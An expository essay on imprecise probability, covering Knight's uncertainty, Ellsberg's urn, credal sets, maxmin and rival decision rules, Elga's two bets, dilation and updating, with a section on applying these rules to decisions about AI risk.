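# Knightian uncertainty, credal sets and imprecise probability as a basis for infra-Bayesianism

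## From Knight's uncertainty to sets of probabilities

Imprecise probability represents an agent's beliefs with a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution of orthodox theory. It is an answer to the old question of what an agent should believe when its evidence does not fix a probability. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, builds on this answer. It concerns agents in a world that none of their hypotheses describes exactly.

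The orthodox answer is Bayesian. The agent starts with a prior, a single probability distribution over all the ways the world could be, and judges each option by its expected value. To compute this, the agent multiplies the option's value in each state by the probability of that state and adds the results. A ticket that pays 60 dollars if a fair die shows a six has an expected value of 10 dollars. When evidence comes in, the agent conditions on it by dropping the states it rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one, which gives p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E). If the agent learns that the die shows an even number, the probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and the ticket's expected value rises to 20 dollars.

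This works well for dice, but a Bayesian must also assign precise probabilities where the evidence is thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the problem with two coins. One has come up heads about fifty times in a hundred tosses. Nobody has ever tossed the other, and its bias could be anything. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either side will give heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins, despite having a lot of evidence about one and none about the other. Bayesians can reply that the difference shows up later, because one more toss will hardly move the probability for the tested coin but may move it a lot for the other. That is true, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin today, as many people do.

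### Knight's distinction

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight complained that the word "risk" covered two different things, one measurable and the other not. He kept "risk" for the measurable kind, which he said "is not in effect an uncertainty at all", and used "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind.

Knight separated risk from uncertainty to explain profit. Perfect competition pushes the price of a good down to its cost and leaves the entrepreneur no profit, yet real businesses make profits and losses. Some economists had explained profit as the reward for bearing risk, but Knight thought measurable risk could not explain it. If people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of cases, by calculation or from past statistics, they can pool the cases and remove most of the uncertainty from their plans. Knight thought pooling fails when a situation is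 too nearly unique to belong to a group, and his best example was the exercise of judgement about the future course of events. He attributed profit to this kind of uncertainty.

Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, when the evidence does not supply a single probability. Knight himself did not expect this kind of uncertainty to change how anyone decides a single case. He wrote that a person facing an isolated decision expresses an opinion as some number of successes in some number of trials, then treats it like any other probability. If he was right, the distinction between risk and uncertainty matters for the theory of the firm but matters little for the theory of choice.

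### Ellsberg's urn

Forty years later, Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described choices that contradict Knight on this point. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in an undisclosed proportion (Ellsberg used black instead of blue). Someone will draw one ball at random, and a winning bet pays 100 dollars. Bet I wins on red and bet II on blue. Bet III wins on red or yellow, and bet IV on blue or yellow.

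Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. Both preferences are easy to understand, since bets I and IV have known chances of winning, 1/3 and 2/3, while the chance for II could be anything from 0 to 2/3 and the chance for III anything from 1/3 to 1. But no single probability distribution fits both preferences. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, blue and yellow. An agent that maximises expected value and prefers I to II must have r > b. If it also prefers IV to III, then b + y > r + y, so b > r, which contradicts the first inequality.

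Risk aversion does not explain these choices. Every bet pays either 100 dollars or nothing, so the value the agent places on 100 dollars scales all the expected utilities equally and cannot change their ranking. The choices violate the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage, which says that if two options pay the same in some state, the size of that shared payment should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and changing that payment to 100 dollars turns them into bets III and IV.

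Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He reported that the pattern was very common and that some people, including Savage, stuck to it after reconsidering their choices in light of the axioms. Others, including Paul Samuelson, obeyed the axioms or said they would.

Laboratory results since then vary greatly with the design of the experiment. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) cites a 2015 review by Oechssler and Roomets in which slightly more than half the subjects across 40 experiments were ambiguity averse. Much of that aversion comes from a simpler set-up with two urns, one holding equal numbers of red and black balls and the other holding them in unknown proportion. *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency* (Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues, 2016) quotes a tally by Chew and colleagues in which an average of 66 per cent of responses were ambiguity averse in ten two-urn studies, compared with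 27 per cent in seven studies that used a single urn like the one above.

Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, varied the share of red in decks of coloured cards to find where subjects became indifferent between bets. A short series of choices located the share at which a subject found bets I and II equally good (r1), and another series did the same for bets III and IV (r2). Anyone with a single probability distribution has r1 = r2. Someone with r1 below r2 will show Ellsberg's pattern whenever the share of red falls between them. The experimenters counted out the cards in front of the subjects and shuffled them by machine, to remove any suspicion of a rigged deck. In about a third of the observations, both values were close to 1/3, as expected if a subject treats the two unknown colours as equally likely. The experimenters found modest ambiguity aversion,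 but the amount depended on the criterion used. Judged by r1 alone, 73 per cent of the observations in the last version of the experiment would have counted as strong ambiguity aversion.

The 2016 follow-up compared four versions of the card experiment, some framed as gains and some as losses, with 80 to 90 subjects each. Around 45 per cent of the results had r1 below r2, and around 30 per cent met the stricter test of r1 below 1/3 and r2 above it. Between 36 and 52 per cent, depending on the version, were consistent with the sure-thing principle. Noise does not seem to explain the aversion, since Voorhoeve and colleagues found the aversion about as common among subjects who answered repeated questions consistently as among those who did not.

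A different method gives a similar split. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 subjects divided a budget among three securities, each of which paid out in one of three states. One state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions, as in the urn, but here the securities had prices. A model with ambiguity attitudes better explained the choices of 42.9 per cent of the subjects, and a model with a single uniform distribution better explained those of 44.8 per cent.

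Some of the ambiguity aversion may be distrust. In most of these experiments somebody knows what is in the urn, and it is sensible to avoid betting against someone better informed. Chen's *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* removed that asymmetry but kept the ambiguity, and the subjects then preferred the ambiguous bet. Measured aversion also depends on how the question is asked. When the subjects in *What I Disbelieve* rated their degrees of disbelief, only 6.4 per cent were ambiguity-averse.

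Ellsberg's pattern is common but not universal, and for some of the people who show it, a single prior plus a suspicion of being cheated would fully explain their choices. But if even one person trusts the experimenter, thinks it over and still prefers I to II and IV to III, the proof shows that this person's beliefs about the urn are not a single probability distribution.

### Credal sets and lower expectations

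Ellsberg noticed that the subject is not totally ignorant, because they know that exactly a third of the balls are red. A totally ignorant person who looked only at the best and worst outcomes would be indifferent among the four bets, since those outcomes are the same for each. Ellsberg represented the remaining uncertainty as the set of distributions (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) over red and the two other colours, with λ anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

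The philosopher Isaac Levi called this a credal set. It is a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents one state of belief. The lower expectation of a bet is its smallest expected value over the set, and the upper expectation is its largest. For the urn, where b is the probability of blue, the lower and upper expectations are as follows.

| Bet | Wins on | Expected value (prize = 1) | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
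|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | blue | b | 0 | 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Lower expectation ranks bet I above II and bet IV above III, which is Ellsberg's pattern. Whether an agent should choose by lower expectation, a rule known as maxmin, is a separate question. The set also contains information that a list of probability intervals would lose. Blue and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3, but their probabilities add up to exactly 2/3 in every member of the set, which is the only reason bet IV has a precise value.

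The set need not contain every probability distribution that the evidence permits. If it includes the full range of probabilities for blue, bet II has a lower expectation of zero, so an agent that ranks bets by lower expectation would take bet I even if the urn held one red ball and 89 of unknown colour. Binmore and colleagues found that this prediction did very badly. An agent whose set keeps the probability of blue between 1/4 and 5/12 still shows Ellsberg's pattern when a third of the balls are red, because bet II then has a lower expectation of 1/4 and bet III has one of 7/12. But it would switch to bet II if there were few enough red balls.

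The urn allows only 61 compositions, from no blue balls to 60, but the credal set also contains every mixture of them because it must be convex. Adding these mixtures does not change any lower expectation, because the expected value of a bet under a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of its two expected values, and an average cannot be less than the smaller of the numbers averaged. Closing the set adds its limit points, which guarantees that some member attains the minimum.

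Mixing distributions can destroy independence between events. Suppose an agent is certain that two events are independent, and thinks that both have probability 1/3 or both have probability 2/3. In an even mixture of those two distributions, each event has probability 1/2, so independence would require a joint probability of 1/4, but the mixture gives 5/18. An agent that cares about independence itself has a reason to leave such mixtures out of its set, even though including them changes no bet's lower expectation.

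### Prices, and what the set stands for

Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) interprets these quantities as buying and selling prices. The agent will buy a bet for any amount below its lower expectation, which Walley calls the lower prevision, and sell it for any amount above the upper prevision. For bet II, with the prize scaled to 1, this agent will pay nothing to buy and will sell only for more than 2/3. At prices in between, it may decline to trade. A Bayesian's two prices coincide, so one side of any bet is always acceptable.

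Not every list of buying prices makes sense. Someone who would pay 0.4 for a bet on each of the three colours could end up paying 1.2 for a certain return of 1. Walley's coherence conditions exclude this and some subtler faults. Write L(f) for the lower prevision of a gamble f, where a gamble is any schedule of payoffs. When L covers all gambles, there are three conditions:

- L(f) is at least the smallest payoff of f.
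- L(cf) = c·L(f) for every positive number c.
- L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g).

The inequality in the last line allows for imprecision. A bet on blue and a bet on yellow each have a lower prevision of 0, but together they make bet IV, which has a lower prevision of 2/3. The agent will pay for the two bets together but not for either one alone, because they hedge each other. If the inequality is replaced with an equality for all gambles, the lower prevision becomes the ordinary expected value under a single distribution. Walley also proved that a lower prevision is coherent exactly when it is the lower expectation of some set of probability distributions, so prices and credal sets are two descriptions of the same object.

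Levi distinguished beliefs that are hard to elicit, where the agent has a definite degree of belief that introspection or questioning fails to find, from beliefs that are indeterminate even to an agent with perfect insight into itself. He therefore resisted treating the set as a list of candidates for the agent's real probability. Ellsberg's urn shows why the distinction matters, an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from Katie Steele's work. If the set only reflected poor introspection, some distribution in it would be the agent's true one, and rational choices would maximise expected value under that distribution. The proof above shows that no distribution can make both preferences, I over II and IV over III, maximise expected value, so anyone who defends them as rational has to accept that the indeterminacy is real.

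### Belief functions

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a related representation based on evidence. A belief function starts from masses, non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the agent may place a mass on a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. For the urn, mass 1/3 goes on red and mass 2/3 on "blue or yellow". The belief in an event is the total mass on groups contained in it, which gives 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "blue or yellow". These equal the lower expectations of the four bets. The distributions that give every event at least its belief are exactly the credal set (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ).

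Every belief function on a finite set of outcomes defines a credal set in this way, but many credal sets do not come from a belief function. For example, an agent might know only that another urn contains balls of three colours and that no colour makes up more than half of them. Each single colour then has a lower probability of 0, and each pair of colours has a lower probability of 1/2. A belief function with these values would need to put mass 1/2 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 3/2, but the masses must sum to 1.

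Belief functions cannot express comparisons between the probabilities of outcomes, for a different reason. Suppose the agent knows only that blue is at least as probable as yellow. The only bound this puts on the probability of an event is that yellow has a probability of at most 1/2. A belief function can express that bound by putting mass 1/2 on "red or blue" and 1/2 on all three colours together. But the bound also admits a distribution with half the probability on red, half on yellow and none on blue, which contradicts what the agent knows. A gamble that pays 1 on blue and loses 1 on yellow has a lower expectation of 0 under the agent's credal set and of −1/2 under the belief function. Lower probabilities of events therefore do not always determine the lower expectations of gambles, and a credal set keeps the information that they leave out.

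## Choosing when there is no single probability

A credal set gives each option a range of expected values, and when the ranges of two options overlap, the agent needs a further rule to choose between them. The best-known one is maxmin, the rule of choosing by lower expectation. For a credal set C and a utility function u, the value of an option f is

V(f) = min E_p[u(f)], taken over every distribution p in C.

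Ranking the bets on Ellsberg's urn by V puts I above II and IV above III, as many people do.

### The axioms behind maxmin

Other rules would also reproduce Ellsberg's pattern. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed what else an agent commits itself to by using this one in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). Options in their theory can pay out in lottery tickets with known odds, so the agent can mix two options, for instance by tossing a fair coin after the draw to decide which of them pays.

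Under orthodox theory's independence axiom, an agent that prefers f to g must also prefer a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, whatever h is. Ellsberg's pattern violates this axiom. Let h be a bet on yellow. An even mixture of h and bet I gives a 50% chance of the prize on red or yellow, so it is equivalent to bet III with half the chance of winning. Likewise, an even mixture of h and bet II is equivalent to bet IV with half the chance of winning. The axiom therefore requires anyone who prefers I to II to prefer III to IV.

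Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the axiom only when h is constant, meaning that it pays the same in every state, and call this weaker version certainty independence. The bet on yellow is not constant, and mixing it in removes the ambiguity from bet II while adding some to bet I, so a change of preference does not violate the weaker axiom. Scaling all the stakes up or down, or adding the same sure payment to every option, still must not change the ranking. An agent that is cautious about large bets but not small ones violates this requirement.

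Their other new axiom, uncertainty aversion, concerns hedging. If the agent is indifferent between two options, it must like any mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, suppose a fair coin decides between a bet on blue and a bet on yellow. The chance of winning is then 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so a maxmin agent values the mixture as much as bet I, even though it values the blue and yellow bets at zero on their own.

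The theorem adds some standard conditions: the agent can rank any two options, its preferences are transitive and continuous, and it never prefers an option that is worse in every state. An agent meets all of these conditions exactly when some utility function and some closed convex set of distributions represent its choices by the maxmin formula. This set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all options. The proof shows that V satisfies Walley's conditions for coherent prices and is therefore a lower expectation. Certainty independence gives the condition on scaling, uncertainty aversion gives the one on sums, and the standard conditions give the rest.

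The minimum in the maxmin rule comes from a preference for hedging, together with the requirement that rescaling all payoffs or adding the same sure amount to every option doesn't change the agent's ranking. Critics often call the rule paranoid, as though the agent believed that nature would pick the worst distribution out of spite, but the axioms include no such belief.

But the theorem derives the set from the agent's choices, so the set may not match the agent's evidence. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, gives the example of someone who acts as if an unknown urn held between 40 and 60 per cent black balls. This person may have some information about the urn, or may have none and tolerate uncertainty well, and their choices would be the same either way. If two maxmin agents have the same utilities, the one with the larger set counts as more averse to uncertainty. This matters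 for public decisions, where experts are supposed to supply the facts and society the values, because a set that mixes facts and values cannot be split into a part for each group to supply.

Hill also doubts that uncertainty aversion holds generally. If the balls can have ten colours instead of two, people tend to prefer betting on the unknown urn. If those preferences are reasonable, rationality cannot require uncertainty aversion.

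### Rules that leave options unranked

Maxmin ranks every pair of options, even where the agent knows almost nothing. Under the unanimity rule, the agent prefers one option to another only if every distribution in the set favours it. Hill points out that maxmin keeps the complete ranking of orthodox theory but drops the sure-thing principle, while unanimity keeps the sure-thing principle but drops the complete ranking. With Ellsberg's urn, unanimity ranks neither I against II nor III against IV, so it permits Ellsberg's choices but doesn't predict them.

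Having no preference in this sense differs from being indifferent, and the difference can affect behaviour. Suppose an agent favours neither of two tickets, one that pays 100 dollars on blue and one that pays 100 dollars on yellow, and someone adds a dollar to the blue ticket. An indifferent agent would take the blue ticket. An undecided agent still has no preference, because the extra dollar does not settle which colour is more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this insensitivity to small improvements as evidence against the view that choices can never distinguish indecision from indifference.

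An undecided agent must still do something. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, the economist Truman Bewley drops the assumption that preferences are complete and adds an assumption of inertia, under which the agent gives up the status quo only for something it prefers. Maximality, which needs no status quo, permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, is stricter and permits an option only if it is the best available under at least one distribution in the set.

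These rules disagree when the agent chooses between the blue ticket, the yellow ticket and 30 dollars in cash. If b is the probability of blue, the tickets have expected values of 100b and 66.67 − 100b dollars.

| Rule | Blue ticket | Yellow ticket | 30 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | rejected | rejected | chosen |
| Maximality | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| E-admissibility | permitted | permitted | rejected |
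| Bewley's rule | kept if already held | kept if already held | kept if already held |

Maxmin selects the cash because each ticket could be worth nothing. Maximality permits the cash because neither ticket beats it under every distribution. E-admissibility excludes the cash because it is never the best option. The expected values of the tickets always add up to 66.67 dollars, so at least one ticket is worth 33.33 dollars or more.

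If the agent can toss a coin to pick a ticket, all four rules reject the cash, because the coin toss is worth 33.33 dollars under every distribution. More generally, an option that is not the best under any distribution is worse, under every distribution, than some random mixture of the others. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore disagree only when the agent cannot randomise.

Under Bewley's rule, two agents with the same beliefs and tastes will act differently if one started with the blue ticket and the other with the cash. This makes the rule hard to defend as a standard of rationality, though it may describe many organisations well.

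### Softer relatives of maxmin

Economists have also adapted maxmin. David Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility replaces the credal set with a capacity ν, which gives each event a single number but need not be additive. With the states ordered from best payoff to worst, V(f) = Σ u(f(sᵢ)) · [ν(s₁, …, sᵢ) − ν(s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)]. The agent then doesn't have to specify a whole set of distributions. This rule agrees with maxmin when ν is convex, meaning that ν(A or B) + ν(A and B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B), as it is for every belief function. Alpha-maxmin addresses the worry that maxmin ignores good prospects by setting V(f) = α · min E_p[u(f)] + (1 − α) · max E_p[u(f)]. For the urn, any α above 1/2 gives Ellsberg's pattern. Variational preferences let distributions count by degrees, instead of fully or not at all. They use V(f) = min {E_p[u(f)] + c(p)} over all distributions, where the penalty c(p) is larger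 for less credible ones. Maxmin is the case where c is 0 inside the credal set and infinite outside it. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent take c(p) = θ · R(p‖q), where the relative entropy R measures how far p departs from a reference model q. This suits an agent that has one good model and suspects that it is slightly wrong. The smooth model, V(f) = Σ μ(p) · φ(E_p[u(f)]), addresses Hill's complaint by separating information from taste: μ gives the agent's probabilities for the distributions themselves, and the concave function φ expresses its dislike of ambiguity. However, the agent then needs precise probabilities over the distributions.

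### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers object to all such rules. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational agent always has precise probabilities, because no rule for acting on imprecise ones is acceptable. His argument uses two bets on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses 10 dollars if H is true and wins 15 otherwise. Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise. The agent cares only about money, knows in advance that it will be offered A and then B, and learns nothing about H in between.

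Together the bets pay 5 dollars for certain, so Elga holds that a rational agent must accept at least one of them. An agent with a single probability always does, since A is worth taking if the probability of H is below 0.6, and B if it is above 0.4. If the probability of H instead ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of bet A ranges from −5 to 12.50 dollars, and that of bet B from −7.50 to 10 dollars. A maxmin agent that considers each bet by itself refuses both and forgoes a sure 5 dollars. Maximality also permits refusing both.

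The natural reply is that the agent should choose between whole plans.

| Plan | Result if H | Result if not H | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept A only | −10 | 15 | −5 |
| Accept B only | 15 | −10 | −7.50 |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Maxmin picks the plan of accepting both. Maximality rules out refusing both, because accepting both is better under every distribution. It permits the other three plans.

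Elga doubts that an agent has any reason to stick to such a plan. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise opinion about rain. If she is offered only bet B, she may refuse it. If she has already refused bet A, the plan requires her to accept B, although B has the same monetary consequences in both cases and her beliefs about rain are the same. Elga concludes that she cannot be rationally required to accept B in one case but not the other, and that a bare rule against breaking plans is no better than a rule against breaking mirrors.

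This works against maximality but not against maxmin. A maxmin agent that looks ahead and counts its total winnings will accept B if it has accepted A, because accepting B brings its total to a sure 5 dollars, while refusing B leaves it with a lower expectation of −5 dollars. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B and end up with nothing. Knowing this, it accepts A at the start. It never has to keep to a plan it would rather abandon, and it treats B exactly as Sally does whenever it holds nothing else. Elga lists Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule among those that permit refusing both bets, but with full disclosure the rule permits this only for an agent that ignores what it already knows about the second offer.

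Under maximality, an agent that looks ahead can still end up refusing both bets. It may refuse A because it expects to accept B, and then find that refusing B is also permitted. To avoid this, it must give some weight to its earlier intention, a requirement Elga rejects. Levi accepted that an agent may refuse both bets, and saw no obligation to use the same distribution in both decisions. Elga also objects to letting each choice narrow the agent's beliefs, so that refusing A raises the probability of H to between 0.6 and 0.8. Under that rule, putting on a rain poncho would make the agent confident of rain. He also rejects betting by the midpoint of the range, which would price a ticket that pays 100 dollars if H is true at exactly 45 dollars. Such an exact price is hardly justified if the evidence does not support an exact probability.

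Other philosophers have challenged the principle itself. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not established it, and Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The look-ahead solution, however, requires a maxmin agent to keep track of all its bets at once, because the value of each bet depends on everything else the agent holds. It also assumes that the agent learns nothing between the offers, since new evidence can make the agent prefer to abandon its plan.

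### Setting priorities about AI risk

The choice of rule matters in practice to people deciding which work on AI risk to support. Suppose a project's expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from −2 to 5 over the credal set. Maximality and E-admissibility permit either funding the project or not. A maxmin agent does not fund it, and neither does an agent that follows Bewley's rule and regards inaction as the status quo.

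The maxmin verdict depends on assigning inaction a value of zero under every distribution. Suppose one distribution gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of survival without the project and 30 per cent with it, and another gives 90 per cent without it and 85 per cent with it. The project's effect ranges from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 10, so maxmin applied to the effect recommends inaction. Maxmin applied to the chance of survival itself recommends the project, because the worst case is 30 per cent with the project and 20 per cent without it. As with Elga's bets, the answer changes when the agent evaluates its whole situation. Maximality avoids this problem because it always compares two options under the same distribution.

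DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, defends maximality for such decisions, using the example of a campaign to pause AI development. A pause might give safety research and political institutions time to catch up. It might also bind only the careful developers, or come too early, when AI systems are still too unlike the dangerous ones for the research to carry over. After much thought, someone may be unable to say whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. Pressed for a best guess, they would say "lower", but the guess feels arbitrary. DiGiovanni thinks this person may decline to guess, though he does not insist that beliefs about a pause should be this indeterminate.

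Slightly better evidence would also leave such a person undecided. If they give some weight to an open letter calling for a pause, and its signatures rise from 34,000 to 40,000, every distribution in their set shifts a little towards the pause, but the set still contains distributions on both sides. Research that settles only the tractable questions may also leave them undecided. They can still choose between the permitted options on other grounds, such as a duty to address present wrongs.

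A precise Bayesian can answer that some distributions seem more plausible than others, so the agent should average them, weighted by plausibility. DiGiovanni replies that the weights would be as arbitrary as the original guess. Equal weights do not help, because what counts as equal depends on how one describes the problem. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, spreading probability evenly over the side length gives a 1/2 chance that a cube's side is under half a metre, while spreading it evenly over the area of a face gives 1/4.

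A better answer comes from Lewis, who argues in a passage DiGiovanni quotes that precise forecasts of hard geopolitical questions beat chance, so similar guesses about which actions are better should be worth something. DiGiovanni grants that precision can carry information, but doubts that success in geopolitics transfers to the distant future, where nobody has a record. This objection is fair, but it applies mainly to questions such as what a pause would do to civilisation over thousands of years. Whether governments would enforce a pause is close to the questions that forecasters already answer well.

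The more an agent cares about such distant effects, the less guidance maximality gives. DiGiovanni cites a 2020 argument by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen that maximality permits donating to either the Against Malaria Foundation or the Make-a-Wish Foundation, because bednets may affect population growth, with long-run consequences that nobody can weigh. Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness. Some take it as a refutation of imprecise beliefs, while DiGiovanni attributes it to the aim of caring impartially about all consequences. Maximality's verdict can also depend on the exact edges of the credal set, which DiGiovanni concedes are partly arbitrary. A project whose expected value ranges from 0.1 to 5 across the set is better than inaction under every distribution, but one that ranges from −0.1 to 5 is not.

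If Elga's argument succeeded, it would remove the predicament altogether. Vasco Grilo shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026 and gave it as the reason he was not concerned by one argument of this kind. But a maxmin agent can take the sure 5 dollars from Elga's two bets and keep its imprecise beliefs, so the bets do not show that a rational agent must have a best guess about a pause.

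Policymakers face a related problem when experts give them a single probability of an AI catastrophe, often called p(doom). *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two more numbers from Dempster and Shafer's theory of belief functions. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Lohn's example is a die with one face known to carry a star, two known to be blank and three unseen. The Belief that a star will come up is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6, while someone judging by the three visible faces would put the probability at 1/3. To get these numbers for AI, Lohn would also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

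The answers could show where experts really disagree. In one study, a group concerned about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a sceptical group put it at 0.001. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005, if the sceptics assigned 0.4995 to evidence against a catastrophe, the concerned group assigned only 0.0015, and both assigned the rest to ignorance. The figures for Belief, evidence against and ignorance are hypothetical, since nobody asked the two groups the extra questions.

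Combining the answers of several experts is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. Dempster's rule for combining evidence gives a combined Belief of 0.32 if the remainder is ignorance, but 0.042 if the remainder is certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn acknowledges that different combination rules can produce strange and varied results, and that experts may be less accurate with these measures than with probabilities, which they have practised more.

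The brief is about communicating risk and gives no rule for acting on the gap between Belief and Plausibility. For the hypothetical concerned group, Belief is 0.0005 and Plausibility is 0.9985. Lohn warns that it is not always appropriate to read these numbers as bounds on a probability. If a policymaker does read them that way, guarding against the worst case would mean treating catastrophe as nearly certain, while following maximality could justify almost any policy whose merits depend on that probability.

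## Updating a set of probabilities

In Elga's example, the agent gets no new evidence between the two bets. When evidence does arrive, an agent with a credal set needs a rule for revising it. The usual rule is to drop every distribution that gave the evidence a probability of zero and condition each of the others separately.

Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and announces that it is not yellow. Before the announcement, the agent gave red a probability of exactly 1/3. If blue had probability t, the probability of red is now (1/3)/(1/3 + t), which falls from 1 to 1/3 as t goes from 0 to 2/3. The agent therefore now gives red a range of probabilities from 1/3 to 1, and blue a range from 0 to 2/3.

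Here the agent's belief about red becomes less precise only because of the particular evidence it heard. If the agent had heard that the ball was yellow, it would have known that the ball was not red. In other cases, a belief becomes less precise whatever the evidence is. Statisticians call this dilation.

### White's coin

The best-known example of dilation comes from a 2010 paper by the philosopher Roger White, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a proposition p. Someone who knows whether p is true takes a fair coin and paints over the heads and tails markings. They write whichever of "p" and "not p" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The agent sees the coin land with "p" facing up, and so learns that it landed heads if and only if p is true.

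Let x be the probability of p, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The coin shows "p" if it lands heads and p is true, or if it lands tails and p is false. The probability of this is x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2. If the coin shows "p", the probability of heads is (x/2)/(1/2) = x. If it shows "not p", the probability of heads is 1 − x. Either way, the agent's probability for heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

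White thinks this shows something is wrong with imprecise probabilities, because an agent that knows nothing about p seems to learn nothing about the coin from seeing "p". He also appeals to the Reflection Principle, under which an agent that knows what it will believe tomorrow should believe it today. This principle implies that the agent should already give heads the whole range from 0 to 1, even though it knows the coin is fair.

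James Joyce and others have replied that the evidence is irrelevant to heads only if x is exactly 1/2. Someone confident of p should become confident of heads on seeing "p", and the set contains distributions that give p a high probability as well as ones that give it a low probability. The agent also ends up with different beliefs in the two cases, which look the same only if each set is reduced to an interval. The distribution with x = 0.9 gives heads a probability of 0.9 after "p" and 0.1 after "not p". These average to 1/2, as Reflection requires, and the same holds for every distribution in the set.

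Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman showed in 1993 that dilation is quite general, and Halpern, in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, finds it in an old puzzle about three prisoners. A fair lottery has picked one of them for a pardon, and the other two will be executed. Prisoner A asks the jailer to name one of the other prisoners who will be executed, and the jailer names B. If A is to be pardoned, the jailer could have named either B or C, and A does not know how the jailer would choose. If the jailer would name B with probability k in that case, A's chance of a pardon is now k/(1 + k), which could be anything from 0 to 1/2. It was 1/3 before the jailer answered, and the range would be the same if he had named C.

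These replies defend the belief well, but acting on it can still be costly. Suppose a maxmin agent can choose between 40 dollars and a ticket that pays 100 dollars if White's coin lands heads. Before the toss, the ticket is worth 50 dollars, so the agent prefers it. Once the agent sees the coin, the ticket's lower expectation is zero whichever side is up, so the agent takes the 40 dollars. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 10 dollars not to look. A precise Bayesian never has a reason to pay to avoid information in a case like this.

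### When the plan reverses

The agent that changes its mind about the ticket violates dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to keep preferring the same plan after it learns something. Ellsberg's urn produces the same problem. At first, a maxmin agent prefers bet IV (blue or yellow), whose lower expectation is 2/3, to bet III (red or yellow), whose lower expectation is 1/3. If it is then told that the ball is not yellow, it prefers bet III, because bet III can now win only on red, whose lower probability is 1/3, and bet IV can win only on blue, whose lower probability is 0.

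This reversal is odd because both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow. The agent preferred IV entirely because of what would happen if the ball was not yellow, and it has now learned that the ball is not yellow. The reversal also occurs with a narrower credal set. If the probability of blue is between 1/4 and 5/12, the lowest probability of winning falls from 7/12 to 4/9 for bet III and from 2/3 to 3/7 for bet IV, so the agent switches from IV to III.

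Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show that the choice of updated set is not the only source of the problem. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the choice between bets I and II is a choice between red and blue, and so is the choice between III and IV. An agent that considers only what can still happen must favour the same colour both times. But Ellsberg's preferences require red in the first case and blue in the second. So an agent with those preferences must either abandon one of its plans or let the payoff on yellow influence its choice even though it knows that the ball is not yellow.

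### Enlarging the set

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restore consistency by restricting which credal sets an agent may start with. Their condition, rectangularity, requires the set to contain every combination of a probability for the announcement and a conditional distribution for what follows it. In the urn, the probability of "not yellow" and the conditional probability of red given that announcement both range from 1/3 to 1. Their product is always 1/3 in the original set, whereas the rectangular set includes every pairing of the two.

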